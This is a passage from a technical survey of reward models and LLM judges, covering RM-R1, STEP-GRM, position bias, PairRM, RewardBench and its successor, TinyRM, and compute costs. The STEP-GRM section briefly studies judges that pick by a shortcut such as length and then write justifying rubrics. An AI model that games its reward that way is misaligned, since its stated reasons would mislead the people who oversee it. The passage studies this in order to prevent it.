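Chen, Li and colleagues trained RM-R1 on about 72,000 preference pairs. About 54,000 came from the public Skywork Reward Preference collection, 10,000 were mathematics pairs, and 8,000 were pairs of programs in which one program had a deliberate bug. Two-thirds of all pairs were reasoning problems.

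They first had to remove about 30% of the Skywork collection because a formatting marker in that part revealed which answers were rejected. OpenAssistant's developers suspected a similar surface pattern in their synthetic data.

For the supervised stage, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for about 8,700 pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat questions. Chen, Li and colleagues gave those judgements and the right verdicts to OpenAI's o3, which wrote corrected versions. This method guarantees that the corrected judgements reach the right verdict, but o3 was justifying a choice it had been given, so its reasons may not be what led to the verdict.

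Reinforcement learning then used about 64,000 pairs, with seven judgements per pair and the rewards of 1 and −1 described above. A small penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference.

Some versions were built from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of ordinary chat models, and others from Qwen models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Those in the second group were trained without the supervised stage.

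The table gives accuracy in percent on three benchmarks. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the preferred answer in chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small errors in content and is unaffected by polish. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of realistic request and includes picking the best of several answers.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
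|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen-Instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 have the best averages, but most of their lead comes from RM-Bench, especially its mathematics and code questions. Both scalar models score higher on RewardBench, and prompted GPT-4o scores highest on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 scores below a scalar model of about the same size on RewardBench and RMB and matches it on RM-Bench. Written reasoning seems to require a fairly capable model. Chen, Li and colleagues found that larger models gained more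 from the training, and that accuracy rose as they raised the limit on the length of a judgement from 512 tokens to 8,192.

An experiment tested which parts of the recipe matter by adding them one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-Instruct model and measuring RewardBench accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 85.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | +3.7 |
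| … with rubrics | 90.1 | +0.6 |
| … and sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.8 | +0.7 |
| … and example judgements first (RM-R1) | 91.4 | +0.6 |

Reinforcement learning supplies two-thirds of the total gain, and each of the other parts adds less than a point, but Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The example judgements helped mainly with chat, where accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.3%, while reasoning accuracy fell slightly. They may also help keep training stable, because in a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning without them became unstable near the end.

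Another comparison tests more directly whether writing out a judgement helps. Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the full data to output only the verdict. It averaged 77.4% over the three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. The two were almost equal on RewardBench, at 90.9% and 91.4%, but on RMB the verdict-only model scored 65.9% and RM-R1 73.0%. Their training also differed, because only RM-R1 used reinforcement learning. A smaller test removed that difference by training both models with supervised learning on about 9,000 pairs. The model trained on verdicts alone averaged 76.6%, compared with 79.2% for the one trained on written judgements. Some of that gap may come from knowledge contained in the judgements, which Claude and o3 supplied.

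RM-R1's successors have improved on its scores, though not always through better training. ReasonGRM averages 83.3% on the same benchmarks, but it starts from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scored 90.4% on RewardBench when Chen, Gao and colleagues only prompted it. Their full training process raised this to 92.3%.

### Supervising the reasons as well as the verdict

RM-R1's doubtful claim about vision loss is an example of a wider problem. Rewarding a model for the right verdict does not directly train it to give true reasons. A model could learn that picking the longer answer often works, then write a rubric that makes that answer win. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens and introduces a training method called STEP-GRM to prevent it.

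A STEP-GRM judgement has a rubric, a verdict for each criterion (A, B or tie) and a final verdict. STEP-GRM adds two kinds of supervision to the usual reward.

The first checks the verdict on each criterion. Chen, Zhao and colleagues train a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, to compare two answers on a single criterion. The probe never receives the other criteria or the final verdict, so its verdict can't depend on them. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward equal to the share of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's.

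Suppose the judge writes four criteria for the sickle-cell pair, marks all four as wins for B and chooses B. The probe also favors B on clarity and helpfulness, but scores accuracy as a tie and completeness as a win for A. The judge's reward is 1.7: 1 for the correct final verdict, 0.5 for matching the probe on two of the four criteria and 0.2 for correct formatting. Matching the probe on all four would have raised it to 2.2.

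The other kind of supervision guides the choice of criteria. After the model has written a judgement, the training program runs the same model over that text again, this time with a good reference rubric in the input. It then compares the probability of each token with and without the rubric. If p⁺ is the probability with the rubric and p the probability without it, the token gets the weight

g = σ(5 × (log p⁺ − log p)).

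A token whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 0.97, and one whose probability halves gets 0.03. Training raises the probability of the heavily weighted tokens, so the model learns to write criteria that fit the reference rubric without being shown it. A developer who uses the finished judge needs neither the probe nor the rubric.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues started with about 109,000 preference pairs, for which a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters had written structured judgements. They used 20,000 for supervised training of the judge, 10,000 for the probe and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they chose pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, so that the judge could learn from every pair.

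They then tested the judge on pairs for which people had written their reasons. A language model turned those reasons into reference criteria and verdicts. The table shows, in percent, how often the final verdict was right, how well the judge's criteria matched the reference criteria, and how often its verdicts on the matching criteria were right.

| Training | Final verdict | Match of criteria | Criterion verdicts |
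|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| + reward for the final verdict only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Rewarding only the final verdict improved that verdict but made the reasons for it worse, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues had suspected. Adding the probe mostly improved the verdicts on individual criteria, while adding the reference rubric mostly improved the choice of criteria.

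The gains in ordinary accuracy are smaller. Averaged over RewardBench and RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 79.7% with the full method and 78.3% when rewarded only for its final verdict. With an untrained probe of the same size, it scored 78.5%, so the probe has to be trained for its task. The 8-billion version of STEP-GRM scored 81.5%, compared with 77.7% for the 7-billion RM-R1 built from Qwen-Instruct. On RewardBench alone, a 27-billion scalar model scored 93.8%, compared with 87.2% for the 8-billion STEP-GRM.

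The evidence that the reasons improved is good but not conclusive. A Qwen model wrote the training judgements and another Qwen model prepared the human reasons for the test, so some of the agreement could reflect a shared style. About a third of the criterion verdicts were still wrong. The method also rewards true reasons without checking that the final verdict depends on them, so a model could choose by length and then write an accurate rubric to go with its choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also used STEP-GRM's verdicts to train a language model, which is a more practical test of their quality.

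### Order effects

*Split and Merge* (2023) points out that the order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict when it reads them together, but not when it scores each separately.

Position bias is large in many prompted judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs in both orders and counted how often the judgement failed to reverse when the order was swapped. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Choosing between A and B at random would give 50%, so the Llama model seems to have chosen mostly by position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, the average failure rate across eight judges was 31.4%, and the most consistent judge failed 24.4% of the time.

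The direction of the bias varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on summaries and found that all of them leaned towards the second one. In the 908 cases where order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's result, it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker lean. Most of the models in *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which compares mathematical proofs, preferred the first proof. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. Developers therefore can't correct for order by assuming that every judge prefers the same position.

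Training a judge doesn't necessarily remove its sensitivity to answer order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Instruct version of RM-R1 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.9% when the answers swapped places. Another trained judge, RRM-7B, fell from 75.8% to 29.6% on a similar test. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, stayed stable.

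Written reasoning has mixed effects on order bias. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that compared pairs without a chain of thought had fewer extreme cases. But when judges ranked a whole list of answers, comparing them in pairs first reduced the bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) credits this method to Zheng and colleagues (2023). If a judge picks the explained answer about sickle-cell disease when it comes second, and the bare list when that comes second, its verdicts show only a bias toward the second position. Asking twice doubles the compute, and a tie gives no preference to train on.

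With verdict-token probabilities, a developer can average the two readings instead. Suppose A gets 0.6 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, which leaves B with 0.4 and 0.7. A's average is 0.45, so B wins narrowly, although each reading favoured whichever answer came first.

Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers combine the results from the two orders. Chen, Zhao and colleagues average the accuracy over both orders, while *FormalRewardBench* counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B would score about 52% by averaging, which is close to chance, but it scores 9.4% under the stricter rule because it rarely picks the better proof in both orders.

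PairRM needs the same check, because PairRanker's consistency on news summaries was measured on different data and so doesn't show that encoders are more consistent than generative judges.

### Training compared with PairRM

PairRM learns only from which answer won, while RM-R1 and STEP-GRM also learn from text. Generative judges also have a separate place for a developer's instructions. PairRM does not, so if a developer added "prefer the shorter answer" to its prompt, it would process the words as part of the user's request. However, RM-R1 and STEP-GRM were each trained on a fixed set of instructions, so a developer who changes the instructions should test whether the judge follows the new ones.

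| | PairRM | RM-R1 | STEP-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder (about 0.4 billion parameters) | Qwen-2.5-Instruct or DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, decoders (7 to 32 billion) | Qwen3, a decoder (4 or 8 billion) |
| Label | the preferred answer | the preferred answer, plus about 8,700 written judgements for the Qwen-Instruct versions | the preferred answer, plus written judgements with a verdict on each criterion |
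| Tokens that carry the loss | no output tokens; the loss applies to two scores computed from three marker tokens | every token of the judgement | every token of the judgement, with extra weight for some |
| What a developer can tell it at use time | the prompt and two answers | the prompt, two answers and instructions for judging | the prompt, two answers and instructions for judging |
| Cost of training | two days on one GPU for its predecessor, PairRanker | 8, 16 or 32 H100 GPUs, depending on size, plus judgements from Claude and o3 | 16 A100 GPUs, plus judgements from a 397-billion-parameter model |

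## How accurate are encoder reward models?

LLM-Blender claims that PairRM comes close to GPT-4 and supports this with results on three datasets of paired answers. The score is the percentage of pairs on which a model's judgment matches the recorded preference.

| Model | Auto-J | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 59.05 | 84.62 | 59.00 |
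| UltraRM (13 billion, scalar) | 59.85 | 83.71 | 56.00 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42.70 | 78.73 | 57.12 |
| GPT-4 | 61.90 | 88.69 | 63.87 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.00 | 34.26 |

Auto-J covers eight kinds of task, including summaries, exam questions and code. HHH-Alignment tests whether a model picks helpful, honest and harmless answers. MT-Bench contains people's votes on chatbot replies. Random guessing gets only 34.26% on it, about one in three, so the voters could probably also declare a tie.

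GPT-4 scores 3 to 5 points higher than PairRM on each of three tests, MT-Bench, HHH-Alignment and Auto-J. PairRM's improvement over random guessing is 84% as large as GPT-4's on MT-Bench and 89% as large on HHH-Alignment. The widest gap between the two is on Auto-J's code questions, where GPT-4 scores 69.2% and PairRM 58.3%. PairRM also beats UltraRM, which is about 30 times larger, on two of the three tests.

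These results made the claim reasonable in 2023, but two of the tests resemble PairRM's training data. Anthropic produced both HHH-Alignment and hh-rlhf, one of PairRM's six training datasets. The research group LMSYS published both the MT-Bench votes and chatbot_arena_conversations, another of the six. Even if none of the test pairs were in the training data, the kinds of questions, answers and raters were similar. LLM-Blender reports no check for pairs that appear in both training and test data.

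### How RewardBench works

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, the broader test that Chen, Li and colleagues later used for RM-R1. Most of its pairs have a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. A reward model normally scores the two answers separately and wins the pair if the chosen answer scores higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The pairs fall into five sections:

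- **Chat** (358 pairs) sets a good answer against a clearly weaker one.
- **Chat Hard** (456) includes trick pairs, in which the rejected answer reads well but doesn't do what the prompt asked.
- **Safety** (740) tests whether a model prefers refusals to harmful answers. It also includes harmless questions with alarming words, where the model should prefer the answer to the refusal.
- **Reasoning** (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and human solutions to maths problems with a language model's wrong ones.
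- **Prior Sets** (about 17,200) come from older preference datasets.

The last section counts half as much as the others because its labels are noisier:

overall score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

PairRM's score is (90.2 + 52.2 + 40.1 + 49.0 + 34.8) / 4.5 = 59.2. PairRM can't follow the normal procedure because it scores only pairs.

| Model | Kind | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
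|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | encoder, two answers | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| Better-PairRM | encoder, two answers | 95.5 | 39.3 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 67.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | encoder, one answer | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 54.3 |
| RLHFlow's pair-preference model | 8-billion decoder, two answers | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 85.7 |
| FsfairX | 8-billion decoder, one answer | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
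| ArmoRM | 8-billion decoder, one answer | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | prompted judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

On RewardBench, PairRM scores 25 points lower than GPT-4. RewardBench tested a later version of GPT-4 than LLM-Blender did, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions. PairRM is close to GPT-4 only on Chat, the section most like its training data.

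### Where PairRM fails

Differences in answer length seem to help PairRM on Chat. One subset compares a strong and a weak chatbot whose answers have the same average length, and PairRM scores 75.8% on it, compared with 96.0% and 97.9% on the two similar subsets without this control. OpenAssistant's model, a pointwise encoder, falls much further, from 99.0% and 96.8% to 41.1%. More than ten models in the benchmark score above 90% on the length-controlled subset, so the answers differ in ways a reward model can detect.

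PairRM often picks trick answers, which are polished but don't address the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for tips on buying a used car, the trick answer might give tips on selling one. On one subset of such pairs, built with GPT-4, PairRM picks the right answer only 31.5% of the time. Larger models have the same problem. Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, scores 34.8%.

**Safety** shows the clearest pattern. PairRM preferred a refusal over offensive text in 1 of 100 pairs, and over dangerous instructions in 9 of 100. It chose correctly on 95.2% of the harmless questions that contained alarming words. PairRM therefore seems to prefer the answer that complies, whether or not the request is harmful.

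PairRM's training data is a more likely cause of this result than its design. Better-PairRM, which appears to be maywell's retrained version, preferred the refusal in 94 of the 100 offensive pairs and 73 of the 100 dangerous ones, so the design doesn't force the result. OpenAssistant's model also scores well on Safety. OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* lists four training datasets for it, all of which are among PairRM's six. PairRM's other two are chatbot_arena_conversations and UltraFeedback. UltraRM, which was also trained on UltraFeedback, preferred the refusal in only 28 of the offensive pairs and 30 of the dangerous ones, and Lambert and colleagues describe it as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. UltraFeedback is therefore a plausible cause, though a proper test would require retraining PairRM without it.

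**Reasoning** averages PairRM's scores on code, about 65%, and maths, 33.3%. The code result is weak but better than chance, which is notable for a 0.4-billion-parameter model because the correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens. The maths result is worse than chance, so something in the wrong solutions must raise their scores. A possible reason is that a person wrote each correct solution and a language model wrote each wrong one, and much of PairRM's training data rewards text written by language models.

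Other results suggest that style affects the maths scores. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant scores 95.1% on maths but only about 60% on code. GPT-4 Turbo scores 67.3% on maths, and it's hard to believe the smaller model is so much better at checking mathematics. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain misleading cues.

OpenAssistant's encoder has even stranger results, scoring 100% on Python and 0.6% on C++, although the programs solve the same problems. Either it reacts to some surface feature of the code or something went wrong in the evaluation, so its overall score of 54.3 is a poor guide to what pointwise encoders can do.

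### Familiar data again

The Prior Sets include HHH-Alignment, so they can be used to check LLM-Blender's result for PairRM. Lambert and colleagues measured 83.7% accuracy, close to the 84.62% that LLM-Blender reports. The test has only 221 pairs, so the difference is two pairs. GPT-4's lead over PairRM in LLM-Blender's table is nine pairs.

Other parts of the Prior Sets show how much training on similar data helps. Both encoders below were trained on the datasets that the summaries and the Anthropic helpfulness pairs come from. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

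| Model | Summaries | Anthropic helpfulness | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 76.7 | 70.9 | 33.8 |
| PairRM | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| RLHFlow's pair-preference model | 59.6 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Both encoders score higher than GPT-4 Turbo on summaries but lower on SHP. Lambert and colleagues list SHP among PairRM's training datasets, but LLM-Blender doesn't, and PairRM's score suggests that it wasn't trained on SHP. SteamSHP, a Stanford model that was trained on SHP, scores 79.6%.

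Reward models can lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift. It affects decoders too, since RLHFlow's model is 18 points less accurate on summaries than on SHP. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are much more even, probably because it learned from far more varied text and didn't specialise in any of these datasets.

### What a larger pairwise decoder adds

RLHFlow's pair-preference model, from Dong and colleagues, chooses between two answers by outputting "A" or "B". Like PairRM, it reads both answers together, but it scores higher, at 85.7 overall. It also has about 20 times as many parameters and newer training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using a decoder. It does show that a model that reads answers in pairs can score higher than PairRM.

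FsfairX is the pointwise scalar model that Dong and colleagues trained from the same decoder. The two models score within 2 points of each other on Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. The pairwise model leads by 8.3 points on Reasoning, entirely because of maths, where it scores 94.9% and FsfairX scores 77.9%. Both score about 95% on code. The pairwise model may do better on maths because reading both solutions helps it notice where they disagree, but the gain could also come from the verdict token or from a clearer contrast between human and machine style.

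A reward model doesn't need to read answers in pairs to get a high score either. ArmoRM rates answers one at a time and had the highest score in the paper, 89.0.

Small decoders also scored low in 2024. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which is about the size of PairRM, scored 55.0 when Lambert and colleagues derived rewards from its DPO training. A 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma scored 64.2, below Better-PairRM's 67.6. Because these models differ in data and training, their scores don't show that encoders are better at a given size, but they do mean we can't blame PairRM's low score on bidirectional attention.

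Among Tülu 2 models trained with the same recipe, a tenfold increase in size also raised the score by only 4.4 points, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion. Better data and training might therefore improve an encoder a great deal without making it larger.

### TinyRM

Sarah Pan tested this possibility in July 2025 in *Tiny Reward Models*, which presents TinyRM, a set of reward models built from ModernBERT. This encoder, released in December 2024, has versions with about 150 million and 400 million parameters and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, four times PairRM's limit.

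Pan first tried the usual method for encoders, which adds a small classification layer on top. She also tried labelling every token as part of a good or bad answer. Neither worked as well as having the encoder fill in a blank.

The input for this method starts with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", followed by the two answers, numbered 0 and 1. It ends with a sentence that names the better answer, with its number hidden. The encoder predicts the hidden number, and training raises the probability of the correct one.

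TinyRM therefore combines an encoder, two answers and a verdict token. ModernBERT, its encoder, was already trained to fill in hidden tokens. RLHFlow's decoder has the same advantage, since it was already trained to predict the next token and gives its verdict as "A" or "B". Pan reports a significant difference between using a verdict token and using a classification layer but gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

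Two other techniques limit how much of the encoder changes during training. One is freezing, which leaves the lower layers unchanged and trains only the upper ones. The best number of frozen layers was 26 of 28 for the large chat model, 12 for the reasoning model and 7 for the safety model.

The other technique, DoRA, is a form of low-rank tuning. Ordinary training can change every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank tuning leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about 1.05 million numbers. At rank 128, which Pan used, B and A together contain about 262,000, a quarter as many. DoRA also learns the size of each column separately from its direction:

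W′ = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖,

where m holds the sizes and the division removes the old ones. DoRA helped only the reasoning models. Pan takes this as a sign that the encoder already had some ability to judge reasoning, which a limited change could bring out.

Pan trained a general model on all the data and a specialist for each of three domains. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, with Chat and Chat Hard combined and the Prior Sets left out.

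| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One general model, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
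| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The large reasoning specialist slightly beats a decoder 175 times its size. Recognising human style in the maths pairs can't explain all of this result. If maths and code count equally, as in the original benchmark, the specialist must have scored at least 82.4% on code, even with a perfect maths score. PairRM scored about 65% on code.

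Chat is the weakest domain. Pan suggests that decoders have an advantage because many have already trained on conversations. Training the encoder on OpenAssistant conversations beforehand raised the chat specialist's score to 83.9%, which supports this explanation. Good data on conversational preferences was also scarce.

### What TinyRM's scores mean

The specialists' average of 86.4% comes from three models, each tested only on questions from its own domain. A developer using them would need a way to choose which specialist judges each prompt. A request for code that might be dangerous falls under both safety and reasoning, and those two specialists could disagree.

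A single general TinyRM model scores 75.6%, almost 11 points less. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists do better. Uneven data may be part of the reason, since about 161,000 of the general model's 279,000 training pairs came from hh-rlhf and only 55,000 were for reasoning. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights into one model, but it did not perform well in every domain. The general model still beats OpenAssistant's encoder of the same size by more than 10 points.

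TinyRM also reads both answers together, while the official RewardBench procedure scores them separately. Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison with other models unequal. Results from Dong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it could matter. Their pairwise model gained 8.3 points on Reasoning and 1.9 on Safety, though it also changed the form of output. If an encoder benefits as much from reading both answers, a pointwise reasoning specialist would score about 83%, clearly below the 70-billion-parameter model. Reading both answers still works well for a developer who only needs to choose between two.

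The way Pan chose settings may have raised the scores a little. Pan searched over learning rates, frozen layers and instructions, but does not name a separate dataset for choosing among them. If Pan used RewardBench to choose, the specialists are partly tuned to the benchmark used to evaluate them.

The Chat column in Pan's table combines Chat and Chat Hard, and gives OpenAssistant's encoder 82.8%. Lambert and colleagues gave the same model 83.2% on Chat and 22.8% on Chat Hard, which comes to 49% over all 814 prompts. The public leaderboard may have changed in the meantime, or Pan's weighting may favour the easier section. Either way, TinyRM's 78.8% isn't comparable with the Chat or Chat Hard scores in the earlier table.

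### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best reward models, including the largest versions of RM-R1, scored above 90% on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with new data, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). In five of the domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, all written by language models. The reward model gets credit only if it ranks the good answer first, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses a different measure, on which random guessing scores below 25%.

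Best-of-four scoring lowers results even if the answers are no harder to judge. Suppose a model prefers the good answer to any single bad one with probability p, and let o = p / (1 − p) be its odds. Extending the Bradley–Terry model to four answers gives

chance of ranking the good answer first = o / (o + 3).

| Accuracy on pairs | Expected accuracy with four answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 44% |
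| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |

This is an approximation, because real reward models don't follow the formula exactly. But it suggests that the scoring explains a good part of the drop from the old benchmark to the new one, which *RewardBench 2* reports as about 20 points on average.

The two encoders with published results are OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, with 435 million parameters, and a 184-million-parameter model that an individual developer made by training DeBERTa-v3-base on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback. The developer's Hugging Face documentation gives the smaller model's scores and quotes OpenAssistant's from the official leaderboard.

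| Domain | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | UltraFeedback encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50.3 | 47.1 |
| Factuality | 38.5 | 28.8 |
| Safety | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Focus | 27.7 | 15.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Ties | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 32.0 | 25.3 |

Both encoders score far below the strong entries, which the developer describes as modern decoders with a scoring layer and puts at 61 to 84. The developer also says the smaller encoder performs at the level of random guessing. That is slightly too harsh, because the Ties domain lowers the average. Over the other five domains, it averages 30.1% and OpenAssistant's model averages 36.0%.

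Both encoders score highest on maths. OpenAssistant's model picks the right answer out of four 50.3% of the time, although it scored only 4.3% on the maths pairs in the first RewardBench. In the new test, language models wrote both the good and the bad answers, so a preference for machine-written text no longer leads to the wrong choice. The higher score is further evidence that the old maths scores partly measured style.

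On Focus, the smaller encoder scores well below chance. It must be favouring some feature of the bad answers, perhaps their length, given UltraFeedback's known length bias.

### How much of the fall is distribution shift?

On 1,987 UltraFeedback pairs held out from training, the smaller encoder chose correctly 70.3% of the time, compared with 60.1% for OpenAssistant's model. On RewardBench 2, OpenAssistant's model leads by almost 7 points. Only the smaller encoder was trained on UltraFeedback data, so a developer who relied on the UltraFeedback test alone would have picked the model that did worse on new material.

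The fall from 70.3% to 25.3% overstates the effect of unfamiliar data, because the two tests have different chance levels. By the formula above, 70.3% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 44% accuracy with four answers. The encoder's average without Ties is 30%, which leaves a gap of about 14 points due to unfamiliar data and harder questions together.

The developer also compared the encoder with 15 choices made by one person. It agreed with 6 of them, but 15 choices are too few to distinguish its accuracy from chance.

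Low accuracy on human preference data doesn't always mean that a reward model is poor, even when the model was trained on similar data. An encoder that OpenAssistant built from DeBERTa-v3-large scored 72.2% on summaries and 61.1% on answers written with web searches, both held out from its training sets. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between raters limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%. Answers in RewardBench 2 are meant to have a clear winner, so disagreement between raters is a weaker explanation for low accuracy there.

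### Pairwise encoders are still missing

Both encoders with RewardBench 2 scores are pointwise. PairRM, TinyRM and other pairwise encoders appear to have no published scores on it, so we can't tell from these results whether reading answers together would help. Both scored encoders also belong to the older DeBERTa family, so these results don't cover ModernBERT. Neither encoder receives a reference answer, unlike PrefBERT, the 150-million-parameter model in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

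A pairwise encoder could be evaluated on the test without being redesigned. PairRM could compare all six pairs of answers, preferably in both orders, or use the bubble pass to find a winner with three comparisons.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a scalar reward model that takes all the answers to a question about images or video in one input and scores each of them. It outperformed larger generative and scalar reward models, and using it for reinforcement learning gave better results than using a version that processed one answer at a time. An encoder could do the same for text. ModernBERT's longer input would allow about 2,000 tokens for each of four answers, minus a share of the prompt.

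## How much computation does an encoder save?

LLM-Blender describes PairRM as "super efficient", citing its size of 0.4 billion parameters but no timings. Size is a good first guide to how much computation a model needs, but the saving also depends on the number of input tokens, whether the reward model generates any tokens, and how many comparisons a ranking needs.

### Counting operations

When a transformer processes a token, it uses nearly every parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this to estimate the cost of a pass through the model:

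operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

The estimate is the same for encoders and decoders, so an encoder with 8 billion parameters would need about as much computation as a decoder of that size to process the same text. PairRM saves computation by being small and not generating text, rather than through its bidirectional attention.

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each of two answers has 400. PairRM reads all 1,000 tokens in one pass, which takes 2 × 0.4 billion parameters × 1,000 tokens, or 800 billion operations. A pointwise scalar model reads the prompt again with each answer, so it reads 1,200 tokens. A generative judge reads 1,000 tokens and might write 500 more, and each token it writes takes about as much computation as one it reads.

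| Model | Tokens processed | Operations (× 10¹²) | Multiple of PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 8-billion generative judge, verdict token only | 1,000 | 16 | 20 |
| 8-billion pointwise scalar model | 1,200 | 19 | 24 |
| 8-billion generative judge, 500 written tokens | 1,500 | 24 | 30 |

The second row describes a judge like the "A" or "B" model of Dong and colleagues. For a single pair, it needs fewer operations than the scalar model because it processes the prompt only once. Being generative therefore does not by itself make a reward model require more computation. PairRM still needs only one-twentieth as many operations as this judge, entirely because it is smaller.

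The figure for PairRM is an upper bound. About 131 million of its parameters are in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder only looks up the rows it needs, which takes little computation, but the formula counts about 0.26 × 10¹² operations for the table. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention. For encoders like BERT, *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) gives this as 4 × layers × tokens in the input × width for each token, where width is the length of a token's list of numbers. With 24 layers and a width of 1,024, attention adds only about 0.1 × 10¹² operations, less than the formula overcounts for the table. In larger models the embedding table matters less, according to *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024).

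### Sixteen answers

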